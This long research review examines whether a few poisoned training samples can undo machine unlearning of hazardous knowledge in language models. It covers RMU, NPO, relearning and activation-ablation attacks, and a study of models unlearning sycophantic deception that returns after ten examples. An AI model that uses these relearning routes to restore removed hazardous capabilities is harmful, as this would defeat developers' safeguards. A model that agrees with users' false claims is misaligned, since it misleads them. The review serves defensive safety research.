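# Whether a few poisoned samples in later training can undo machine unlearning

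## Unlearning, poisoning and the question of later training

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen data or knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the current interest to about 2016, when engineers and policymakers wanted a way to honour a person's right to erasure under European privacy law. Researchers have since taken it up as a safety measure. The public web contains papers on pathogens and guides to breaking into computers, and a large language model trained on it learns some of what they contain. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge without the cost of training a new model.

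Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a body of hazardous biology, checks that it now does little better than guessing on questions about the material, and then continues training it on newer web text, a purchased coding dataset and conversations with users. Nobody at the company has checked all of that data. Could a stranger bring the hazardous knowledge back by placing a few examples in it?

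*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the source of both a widely used hazard test and a leading unlearning method, sets this case aside. It considers a company that keeps its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) private and can therefore always apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model. That is a fair answer as long as unlearning does come last.

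### Removing data and removing a capability

The strict definition of unlearning compares the updated model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write D for the training data and F for the forget set, the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the rest of D. Unlearning is exact if the updated model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. The comparison is statistical because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models, so the distributions of possible models must match. Approximate unlearning only requires the distance between the two distributions, under a chosen measure, to stay within a chosen tolerance.

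Retraining from scratch trivially meets the definition, but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's models. It also works only for data that someone can identify, which is another reason Bogen and colleagues put the field's term for it, "gold standard", in quotation marks. A developer can leave out a particular paper on designing viruses, but it cannot leave out "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", because a model may piece that together from patterns spread over many texts. So a model can lose the influence of a document and still produce what the document contained. A model can also stop answering questions about a document that still influences it.

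Unlearning hazardous knowledge aims to remove a capability, and the terms "forget set" and "retain set" have a looser meaning here. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the forget set as text on the subject to be unlearned, such as enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the retain set as related material worth keeping, such as general biology. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers on PubMed. These papers represent the subject and are not a list of what the model was originally trained on.

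Yoon and colleagues think this should be called suppression or obfuscation rather than unlearning. The literature has mostly ignored the distinction, but it matters in practice because there is usually no retrained model to compare with when the target is a capability. Researchers can see that the model no longer answers, but they cannot tell from this alone whether it resembles a model that never learned the subject. Training it further is one way to find out.

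### What researchers test on

Li and colleagues' benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), uses 3,668 four-way multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, and a model trained on all of them must then forget some. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), the model must forget the novels, and a successful one completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with, for example, "a talking cat and a dragon".

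TOFU and WMDP measure different things. TOFU comes with a retrained reference model, which takes little compute to produce because the invented authors appear only in a short final round of training. WMDP has no reference model, and a low score on it shows only that the model answers the questions badly.

### Three methods and their loss functions

All three methods below are forms of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Each minimises a loss, a number computed from the model's behaviour on the data. Here, p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y given prompt x, and p₀(y | x) is the same probability in the original model.

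Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log p(y | x), which makes the training text more likely. Gradient ascent drops the minus sign on the forget set:

L_GA = average over F of log p(y | x)

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the aim is to run the original training roughly in reverse. But this loss has no lower bound. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training can always reduce the loss further. They show that in a simple classifier, an example keeps changing the weights at an undiminished rate even after the classifier has forgotten it. In language models, they saw general performance drop quickly to zero and the output turn into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

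Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. NPO keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget set there:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average over F of log(1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

Here β is a positive number that the developer sets. This loss cannot fall below zero, and it flattens out as the response becomes unlikely compared with the original model. If r is the ratio p/p₀, each example contributes its gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). Both r and the multiplier start at 1. With β at 1, once the response has become a hundred times less likely than it was, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the example contributes little to the update. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent again. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data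 or more, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

Both formulas depend only on output probabilities, so suppressing an answer lowers the loss just as well as erasing whatever produced it. If suppression requires a smaller change to the existing weights, we would expect training to reach it first. This argument is based on the form of the loss and needs to be tested on actual models.

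Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, works on the inside of the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its activation. Write h(t) for the activation of token t at one chosen layer and h₀(t) for the activation in the original model. RMU minimises a sum of two terms:

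L_forget = average over tokens of forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens of retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The vector u is a random direction, drawn once and held fixed. The coefficient c sets how far along u the activations should move, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Training moves the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers have difficulty processing, while keeping the activations on ordinary text near their original values.

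On Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though RMU did some unintended damage to the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text for the retain term after finding that RMU worked better when this text differed clearly from the forget set. With closely related text, the model could relearn during unlearning what it was supposed to lose.

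RMU updates the weights of only three layers. Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and they report in an appendix that fine-tuning on the forget set restored the cybersecurity score.

### Poisoned samples and later training

A poisoned sample is a training example that someone added or altered to change the model's behaviour. The best-known use is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. A backdoored model can behave normally in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

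The poison count is the number of poisoned samples that the model sees in training, and the poison fraction is their share of all the training data. A hundred poisoned samples make up 1% of a dataset of ten thousand examples but only 0.001% of a dataset of ten million. The larger dataset gives a great deal of protection if an attack's success depends on the fraction, but none if it depends on the count.

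Research on poisoning and unlearning often treats unlearning as a remedy for poisoning. Yoon and colleagues describe experiments in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned samples, and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour those samples had caused. Here, the poisoning comes after unlearning and is meant to undo it. Such an attack needs no trigger, and it may not need any hazardous text either. Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge through later training, faster than a model that never had it would learn it. Benign relearning is relearning from data that does not contain the forgotten content. A poisoner who could rely on benign relearning could use samples that look harmless.

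Later training covers any training after the unlearning, and control over the data differs a good deal from one kind to the next.

| Later training | Who chooses the data | Who else can get text into it |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of general text | The developer | Anyone whose writing ends up in the sources |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | The developer | Contractors, data vendors, users whose conversations the developer trains on |
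| Fine-tuning by a customer through the developer's interface | The customer, subject to the developer's checks | Whoever supplied the customer's dataset |
| Fine-tuning by someone who has downloaded the weights | The downloader | Whoever supplied the downloader's dataset |

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers from the bottom half of this table, who hold the weights or can fine-tune through an interface. Such attackers don't need stealth to recover the knowledge, because they can train on whatever works best. Li and colleagues list protection against malicious fine-tuning customers among the benefits of unlearning, but these customers train after the unlearning, so the benefit depends on the knowledge really being gone. Poisoning matters when an honest person trains on data that someone else has tampered with. This applies mainly to the developer's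 own runs, but also to customers or downloaders who use a bad dataset in good faith.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that a few poisoned samples in later training can undo unlearning needs all of the following to be true.

1. Unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights and only hides it. Had the knowledge gone, a poisoner would have to teach the subject again, and a few samples cannot carry a subject.
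2. A few samples are enough to bring the knowledge back when someone trains on them and nothing else.
3. The same few are still enough under dilution, when they sit in a much larger amount of ordinary training data. The ordinary data might wash out their effect. It might also revive the knowledge by itself, in which case the poison was superfluous, so a proper test needs a second run on the same data with the poisoned samples taken out.
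4. An outsider can place the samples there. They have to reach a source that the developer uses and get past its data filtering, the step that leaves unwanted material out of the training data.

The obvious standard for judging whether unlearning has been undone is the model's score before unlearning. Łucki and colleagues measured the original Zephyr-7B at 64.4% on the biology questions and the RMU version at 29.9%, so a rise to 35% after later training would reverse a little of the unlearning, and a rise to 60% would reverse most of it. A higher score isn't sufficient evidence, however, because enough relevant text can teach a model the answers anew. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning for safety as failed if someone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that carries little or no information about the target knowledge. Hu and colleagues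 take the same precaution. In one test, they train the model on excerpts from the Harry Potter books that don't mention Hermione Granger, then check whether it produces her name. If poisoned samples do contain hazardous text, the test should check whether the model also recovers answers that those samples did not supply.

Even a full recovery of a model's original WMDP score would be limited evidence of danger. Li and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions test whether a model has the knowledge, not whether it would pass that knowledge on in a form that helps someone carry out an attack.

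"Few" has to mean both a small number of samples and a small fraction of the training data. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on between 5 and 1,000 examples and saw most of the lost accuracy return at the low end of that range, so it is sensible to read "few" as tens of samples, or a few hundred at most. But in those experiments the examples made up 100% of the training data, whereas the developer in the opening case might have ten such examples among a million others, or 0.001%.

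## Whether unlearned knowledge is removed or only hidden

A few poisoned samples can restore a model's knowledge of biology only if most of that knowledge is still in the model. Łucki and colleagues and Hu and colleagues saw lost answers return after a little fine-tuning, which suggests that it often is. But a model that gives an answer after further training may have learned it from that training. A fast return doesn't rule this out because, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, there is no reliable baseline for how many samples or steps a model would need if the knowledge were really gone.

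### Telling relearning from learning

Deeb and Roger start with a definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine the same training run in a world where it was 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights should come out the same in both worlds, apart from the chance variation between any two runs. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning process. Unlearning removes the fact completely if and only if

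I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, nobody could do better than guess the answer from the unlearned weights, whatever method they used. The answer is hidden if the model has stopped giving it but the mutual information is still above zero. This only works for answers that general knowledge doesn't give away.

Deeb and Roger estimate whether information remains in a model's weights after unlearning by splitting a collection of facts into two groups, T and V, and unlearning both. They then train the model on T and test it on V. The facts have to be independent, as when knowing the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help a model work out the year Pac-Man came out. If training on the first fact leads the model to answer correctly about the second, the second was still in the weights. Training on T makes the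 model answer this kind of question again. Because the same unlearning covered both groups, undoing it for T tends to undo it for V.

The test still needs a control, a model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same training on T. Its score on V shows how much a model can learn about V from the training alone. Deeb and Roger ran this control on a set of invented people with random birth years. The control model reached 31.2% on V at best, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so the training revealed very little about V.

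A few accidental duplicate names in the same dataset were enough to change the result. The unlearned birthdays came back with an early version that contained the duplicates. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the information no longer returned for two of their three unlearning methods.

No such control exists for facts from pretraining, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without text about Pac-Man. For these facts, the argument depends on how carefully the researchers chose them.

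### Recovering facts that the training did not contain

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mostly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic questions, with no subject area in both T and V | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 hazard questions, without those that test skills or overlap with others | Pretraining |
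| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning just before the unlearning |

The experiment went as follows.

1. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions. Four parts formed T and the fifth formed V.
2. They unlearned all five parts, using plain statements of the facts.
3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on multiple-choice versions of the questions in T, trying six learning rates (the size of each training step).
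4. They tested it on the multiple-choice questions in V and kept the best score. They did all this for two choices of V and averaged the results.

They tested RMU, gradient difference, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers to the questions. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In the main results, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

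The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. It was above 88% for all three methods and all three pretraining datasets. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model that only guesses gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original scored 64%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, which is four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing. That would still be most of the knowledge, and the retraining data contained none of it.

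Weak unlearning doesn't explain the result. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until retain accuracy fell to 25%, which makes the model practically useless, and retraining still recovered the dates. In an essay on the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger concludes that current unlearning is much closer to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests, than to removal.

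The exception was Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, and guessing alone would account for most of that recovery. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset that the model had learned through fine-tuning, but the result calls for caution with benchmarks such as TOFU, whose invented authors are also taught to the model in a short final round of training. Unlearning may look more thorough on such benchmarks than it would on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

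They also checked that the test detects knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then made it unlearn them while keeping the first half fixed, so the unlearning couldn't change the layers that had learned the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but training on some of them soon brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%.

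A low score on V would be weaker evidence than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different place in the model, uncovering the facts in T might leave those in V hidden. The test is also hard to apply to skills, because an ability such as writing code is difficult to divide into independent pieces. Some of what makes a person dangerous in a laboratory is presumably also skill.

One reader of Roger's essay thought the test might be too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter could be cut cleanly out of a model, the reader argued, the cut might leave a hole with such a distinctive shape that a little fine-tuning on the subject would restore the missing knowledge. Roger doubted that such a hole would be safe, since people misusing the model might also be able to infer the missing information from it. The definition leads to the same conclusion, because if the shape of the hole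 is enough to work out an independent fact, the mutual information was not zero.

### A case with an exact control

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can retrain one without the forget set as a control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They made a trained model unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes, then fine-tuned it on the other 49,500 images, the retain set.

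Siddiqui and colleagues chose the most atypical aeroplane pictures for unlearning, because a model usually classifies these correctly only if it has trained on them. A classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not that picture was in its training data, so there is nothing to unlearn. The control model, retrained without the atypical pictures, classified just under half of them correctly, and further training on the retain set hardly changed that.

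Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the same level. Fine-tuning on the retain set then raised it from around 50% to nearly 100%, although the model saw none of the forgotten pictures again. The control had the same training and did not improve, so the retain set can't have taught the model the missing pictures. The same contrast appeared when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes. Accuracy recovered both with methods that act on the model's outputs and with Circuit Breakers, which acts on internal activations as RMU does. These results are the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in place, though they concern single images in a small network.

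It also bears on the third premise, because ordinary data alone caused the relearning. Relearning was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new images of the same kind. If language models behave similarly, a developer who reuses old training data after unlearning may run a greater risk than one who uses only new data.

Their diagnosis is that the vulnerable methods barely move the weights. They measured the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and the unlearned weights, treating each model as a point with one coordinate per weight. Methods that left a short distance were generally easier to reverse. They also tested the models that lie between the two:

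θ(a) = (1 − a) · θ_original + a · θ_unlearned, with a running from 0 to 1

If accuracy collapses somewhere along the line between two models' weights, a barrier separates the models. They found a barrier between the original and the retrained control, but none between the original and the easily reversed models. Plausibly, the original weights also fit the retain set very well, so training on it can move a nearby model back towards them. Distance predicted relearning more reliably than the presence of a barrier did.

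Three methods try to address this problem. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training it on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg adds a loss term that rewards distance from the original weights. A third method, which tries to create a barrier, worked less well on CIFAR-10.

With Weight Distortion, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 46% after unlearning and 59% after further training on the retain set. The method also worked quickly, with figures of 44% and 61% after a single pass through the data. But the models that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Weight Distortion left this at 86%, compared with about 94% for a model that unlearning had hardly changed, and the later training raised it only to about 90%. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance on a network twice the size, where Siddiqui and colleagues had reused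 their old settings. These results are not enough to assume that either method would work on a language model with billions of weights.

A simple test can also miss the problem. Siddiqui and colleagues ran a membership-inference test, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data. It was right 51.6% of the time on one model whose unlearning was easily reversed and 52.2% on the retrained control, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

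### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify unlearning in language models by what happens after a short relearning phase that uses no more data than the forget set contained. Forgetting is reversible if relearning restores nearly all of the original performance on the forget set, and irreversible if a large drop remains. It is catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, which Xu and colleagues never observed in their main experiments.

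The experiments mainly used Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, which was made to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single unlearning request, the damage was modest and relearning mostly undid it. After a hundred consecutive requests using gradient ascent at a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning on that set restored it to 80.0%. At a learning rate six times higher, accuracy fell to zero and relearning raised it only to 2.1%, but the model had lost its other abilities too.

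A failure to relearn therefore does not prove that removal succeeded. *Less is More* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model recovered nothing in 30 rounds of fine-tuning because unlearning with gradient ascent had already wrecked it.

Accuracy after unlearning was very low at both learning rates, so it didn't indicate which model would recover. For each layer, Xu and colleagues found the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. They measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane, then averaged this distance over the layers. The result was about 12 for the model that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

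The measure seems useful for comparing runs of one method on one model, but it has no fixed threshold. In the reported results, a Qwen3-14B model at a distance of 40 returned to 77% accuracy on the forget set, while a version of Llama 3 at a distance of 1.3 reached at most 44%.

Their explanation is that answers are very sensitive to small changes in the weights. If unlearning changes the weights by a small amount δ, the log-probability of an answer changes by roughly

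∇ log p(y | x) · δ

where ∇ log p is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the log-probability to each weight. A small δ in the last layers, where this sensitivity is high, can ruin the answer and leave the earlier layers almost as they were. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. The information about a fact that shows in the output can be made very small by changing only the part that turns internal activations into words. The information in the activations depends on the rest of the network, and this change leaves it alone.

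Xu and colleagues also compared different kinds of relearning data, starting from a model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to zero. The table gives its accuracy on that set after relearning.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
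| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The recovery from unrelated text is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because this model had collapsed altogether and training on any ordinary text might restore its general ability to predict words. A model that had never seen the abstracts would presumably also score well above zero on them, but Xu and colleagues compare their results with the original model, not with a model like that. Training on the forget set can also teach the model things it didn't know before unlearning. In one run, it raised accuracy to 83.8%, above the original model's 78.9%.

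In a further experiment, they found a case they call seemingly irreversible, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But retain accuracy also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The experiment does not establish that the unlearning is irreversible, because the relearning used no forget-set data, which had worked best elsewhere.

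Whether hidden knowledge comes back depends on what the later training contains. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a small, controlled experiment in which an edit to the model suppressed a memorised secret. One training step on the secret itself restored it, but during fifty steps on background text from the same domain, its probability stayed below 0.3%, even though a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) could still detect it perfectly. If unlearned hazardous knowledge behaves like this secret, ordinary later training would leave it hidden, and a poisoner would have to supply samples close to the target.

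### Whether hiding is enough

A developer might still consider hidden knowledge safe enough, because most users of a commercial model can only send it prompts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, acknowledges that suppressing the model's behaviour protects against such users under standard conditions. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls knowledge erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay the same. By this definition RMU and NPO erase knowledge, although the paper notes that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety does not strictly require removal.

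Even protection against prompts is hard to verify, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Deeb and Roger cite work in which hand-written attacks got harmful information out of an RMU model that had withstood many automated ones. They add that probes find little of the unlearned knowledge in RMU models, so failing to find it in the activations doesn't show that it has been removed from the weights.

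Even if no prompt recovers the knowledge, the safety argument still depends on the weights staying the same, and later training changes them. Xu and colleagues tested both prompting and relearning on the collapsed model from the table above. Rephrased questions, a standard jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions) and five worked examples in the prompt all left accuracy on the forget set at 0.03% or less. Storing the weights at lower precision, which changes them slightly, didn't recover the knowledge either. Relearning on the forget set restored 78.2%.

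If the developer's own later training makes the hidden knowledge accessible again, any user can get it with a prompt, without training the model themselves. Tests the developer ran before that training don't apply to the new weights.

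## How few samples bring unlearned knowledge back

Relearning is easiest to study when one person chooses every training example, the number of passes over the data and the learning rate, and most published experiments work this way. These experiments show roughly the best an attacker could hope for, since a poisoner would control only a small part of the data and none of the settings.

### Ten passages of general biology

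Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B on very small amounts of text. One was the public RMU model. They trained the other two, one with NPO plus a retain term and, for comparison, one with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training a model to refuse requests. If unlearning removes knowledge and refusal training only hides it, the knowledge should be harder to restore in the unlearned models than in the DPO model.

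The samples came from either WMDP's biology forget set or its biology retain set. After fine-tuning, Łucki and colleagues asked each model 1,273 biology questions and counted the highest-probability option as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide the model's knowledge. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
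| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Five samples restored about 94% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. This amounts to about 410 more correct answers, far more than a model could learn from five scientific abstracts. The ten retain-set samples did almost as well, and a thousand of them fully restored all three models. The retain-set fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. Results on the cybersecurity questions were similar, though there was less accuracy to recover. RMU had lowered the score from 42.6% to 27.7%, and five forget-set samples raised it to 41.7%.

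RMU was therefore easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was more resistant, but it had also damaged the model's general knowledge more, with an MMLU score of 52.1% against 57.1% for RMU. The comparison between methods isn't quite like for like, because the samples had different formats. The RMU model trained on passages from papers, while the other two trained on multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from such papers. The figures for five samples are also the best results that Łucki and colleagues obtained, not averages.

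The ten retain-set samples are described as "unrelated" to the hazardous knowledge. They don't contain the answers, but they are still about biology, and each one is the reply to a request for a biology research article. An attacker would need text from a related subject, which is easy to find and looks harmless. The result doesn't show that ten recipes or ten football reports would have the same effect.

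Neighbouring biology may work so well on the RMU model because RMU's retain term used Wikipedia text, so nothing in the unlearning specifically protected general biology. If RMU disturbs the model's processing of both ordinary and hazardous biology, training on ordinary biology would repair both. This can't be the whole explanation, because the NPO model had trained on questions from the general-biology set during its unlearning, and ten samples from that set still restored two-thirds of its lost accuracy.

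### One change that hides many facts

If the unlearning hid hundreds of facts in the same way, a handful of samples only has to reverse one change.

Łucki and colleagues found evidence of this in attacks that involve no training. For each layer, they compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions. They then removed the direction of the difference from the activations while the model ran. This raised the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. In another attack, they deleted the weights that seemed most responsible for the unlearning, 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, and its accuracy rose to 54.0%. The NPO model recovered less in both attacks, which fits its slower relearning.

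A variant of RMU makes the idea easier to see. RMU trains the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, instead set the target to the original activation plus a fixed vector:

L_forget = average over tokens of forget text of ‖h(t) − (h₀(t) + c·v)‖²

The symbols mean the same as in RMU's loss, except that v is a vector of length one. With a random v, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. Using a direction associated with truthful answers instead worked nearly as well, lowering WMDP accuracy to 28.2%.

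If training reached this target exactly, every original activation would be shifted by the same vector, c·v, and subtracting it would recover the original. A few samples might then be enough to teach the model to stop adding the vector. Dang and colleagues focused on the side effects of choosing different vectors, so the point about relearning is an inference from their loss function, and a real model will only approximate the target.

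### Recovering names and titles that the samples leave out

Hu and colleagues also limited what the relearning data could reveal, and they tested how the result depended on the amount of unlearning and relearning. In their TOFU experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten fictitious authors. The relearning data mentioned only one book by each author. They then asked the model to name each author's other books and counted an answer as a success if it included a correct title.

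The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief, and less often after more unlearning steps. The Harry Potter experiment, where the missing answer was Hermione Granger's name, showed the same pattern. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the books' authors named none of the missing books after training on the same data, so the titles must have come from the unlearned model.

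More relearning did not always help the attack. After 30 steps of unlearning, it recovered titles for 40% of the authors with 30 relearning steps, 30% with 48 and 20% with 60. There were only ten authors, so each of these drops represents a single author, but success fell after about 40 relearning steps at every level of unlearning. One author in the data had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*, and the relearning data mentioned only the first. After 15 relearning steps the model invented a title, after 30 it correctly gave *Le Petit Sultan*, and after 48 it was imitating its new training data and answered "Promise by the River Algiers". In the Harry Potter experiment, a model that answered one question correctly after 400 steps named a different character after 1,600.

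To test whether hazardous knowledge could be relearned, Hu and colleagues used public information. They chose 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write general background on the organisms, substances or software mentioned in each one. A second prompt removed anything that answered the question. They put 70 WMDP questions to the model without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. When gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO was applied through a small set of added weights, the average grade was between 1 and 1.7 after unlearning and between 5.1 and 5.2 after relearning. The original model averaged 5.9.

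These grades are a less strict measure than accuracy, because a fluent and relevant reply can earn a good grade even if some of it is wrong. The 15 questions also involved a fair amount of text, since the prompt asked for at least 800 words on each, or about 12,000 in total. In one example, though, two public articles about influenza were enough to raise an answer's grade from 1 back to 8.

### Ten examples of a deceptive behaviour

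Developers can also try to make a model unlearn a behaviour. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two reasoning models of about 32 billion weights, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both can answer a factual question correctly when asked neutrally, then endorse a user's wrong answer when instructed to keep the user happy. Tang and Khanna call this deception because the model contradicts what it asserts elsewhere.

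One of their unlearning methods trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. This almost eliminated the behaviour on new questions. They then trained the model on examples of the deception, using each example for one step, and measured how often it endorsed a false claim on questions that appeared in neither round of training.

| Later training | QwQ | R1 |
|---|---|---|
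| Original model, before unlearning | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| Unlearned model, no later training | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 steps on honest answers to neutral questions | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| 10 deceptive examples from the forget set | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 10 deceptive examples on questions outside the forget set | 78.8% | 80.6% |

Ten examples restored the behaviour, and the attacker didn't need any of the examples used for unlearning. With 25 examples from the forget set, QwQ reached 85.7%, well above its original rate. These figures come from an automatic text match. With a language model as the judge, the rate was 52% after ten forget-set examples and between 61% and 69% after ten examples on other questions, which is lower but still a large return of the behaviour.

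Some of this was ordinary learning, since the same ten examples also made the original models endorse false claims on 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously resisted. Ten demonstrations can teach a model to agree with users because they all show the same behaviour, but they can't teach a body of biology that way. The result is good evidence that unlearned behaviours come back easily, but weaker evidence about knowledge than the WMDP experiments provide.

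Tang and Khanna also trained versions to resist this attack by simulating 16 steps of it during unlearning. Ten examples from the forget set then left the deception rate at 4.0% for QwQ and 10.7% for R1. But the protection failed on QwQ with 25 examples, and tripling the attacker's learning rate brought the deception rate back to 72.9% for QwQ and 49.5% for R1. The protection seems to hold only up to a threshold, which may depend on the length and strength of the simulated attack. Testing with no more than ten examples would greatly overstate the protection.

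### Whether topic or sentence form matters

The content of the samples clearly makes a difference, since a hundred honest answers did nothing where ten deceptive ones restored the behaviour. A simple formula helps to explain why. Suppose someone trains the model for one small step on a sample s, with learning rate η. The log-probability of a hidden answer a then changes by roughly

η · ∇ log p(a) · ∇ log p(s)

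where ∇ again denotes the gradient. The product is large and positive if the two texts call for similar changes to the weights. It is near zero if they call for unrelated changes, or if the model already predicts s so well that there is little left to learn. Common training algorithms rescale the gradients, so this is only an approximation.

Researchers disagree about what makes the gradients similar. BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), provides relearning text at three levels of relevance. For WMDP, these are the GPT-4 background text described above, general college biology, and 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. Hu, Kale and colleagues consider relearning particularly effective when the new data overlaps with the unlearned material, and in their tests, more relevant text restored more of the unlearned knowledge.

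Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that a flaw in the comparison produced this ordering. BLUR trained for a fixed number of passes over datasets of different sizes, so the larger ones got more training steps. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same number of steps for each dataset and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter experiment, even Lorem Ipsum restored about as much as text on Harry Potter.

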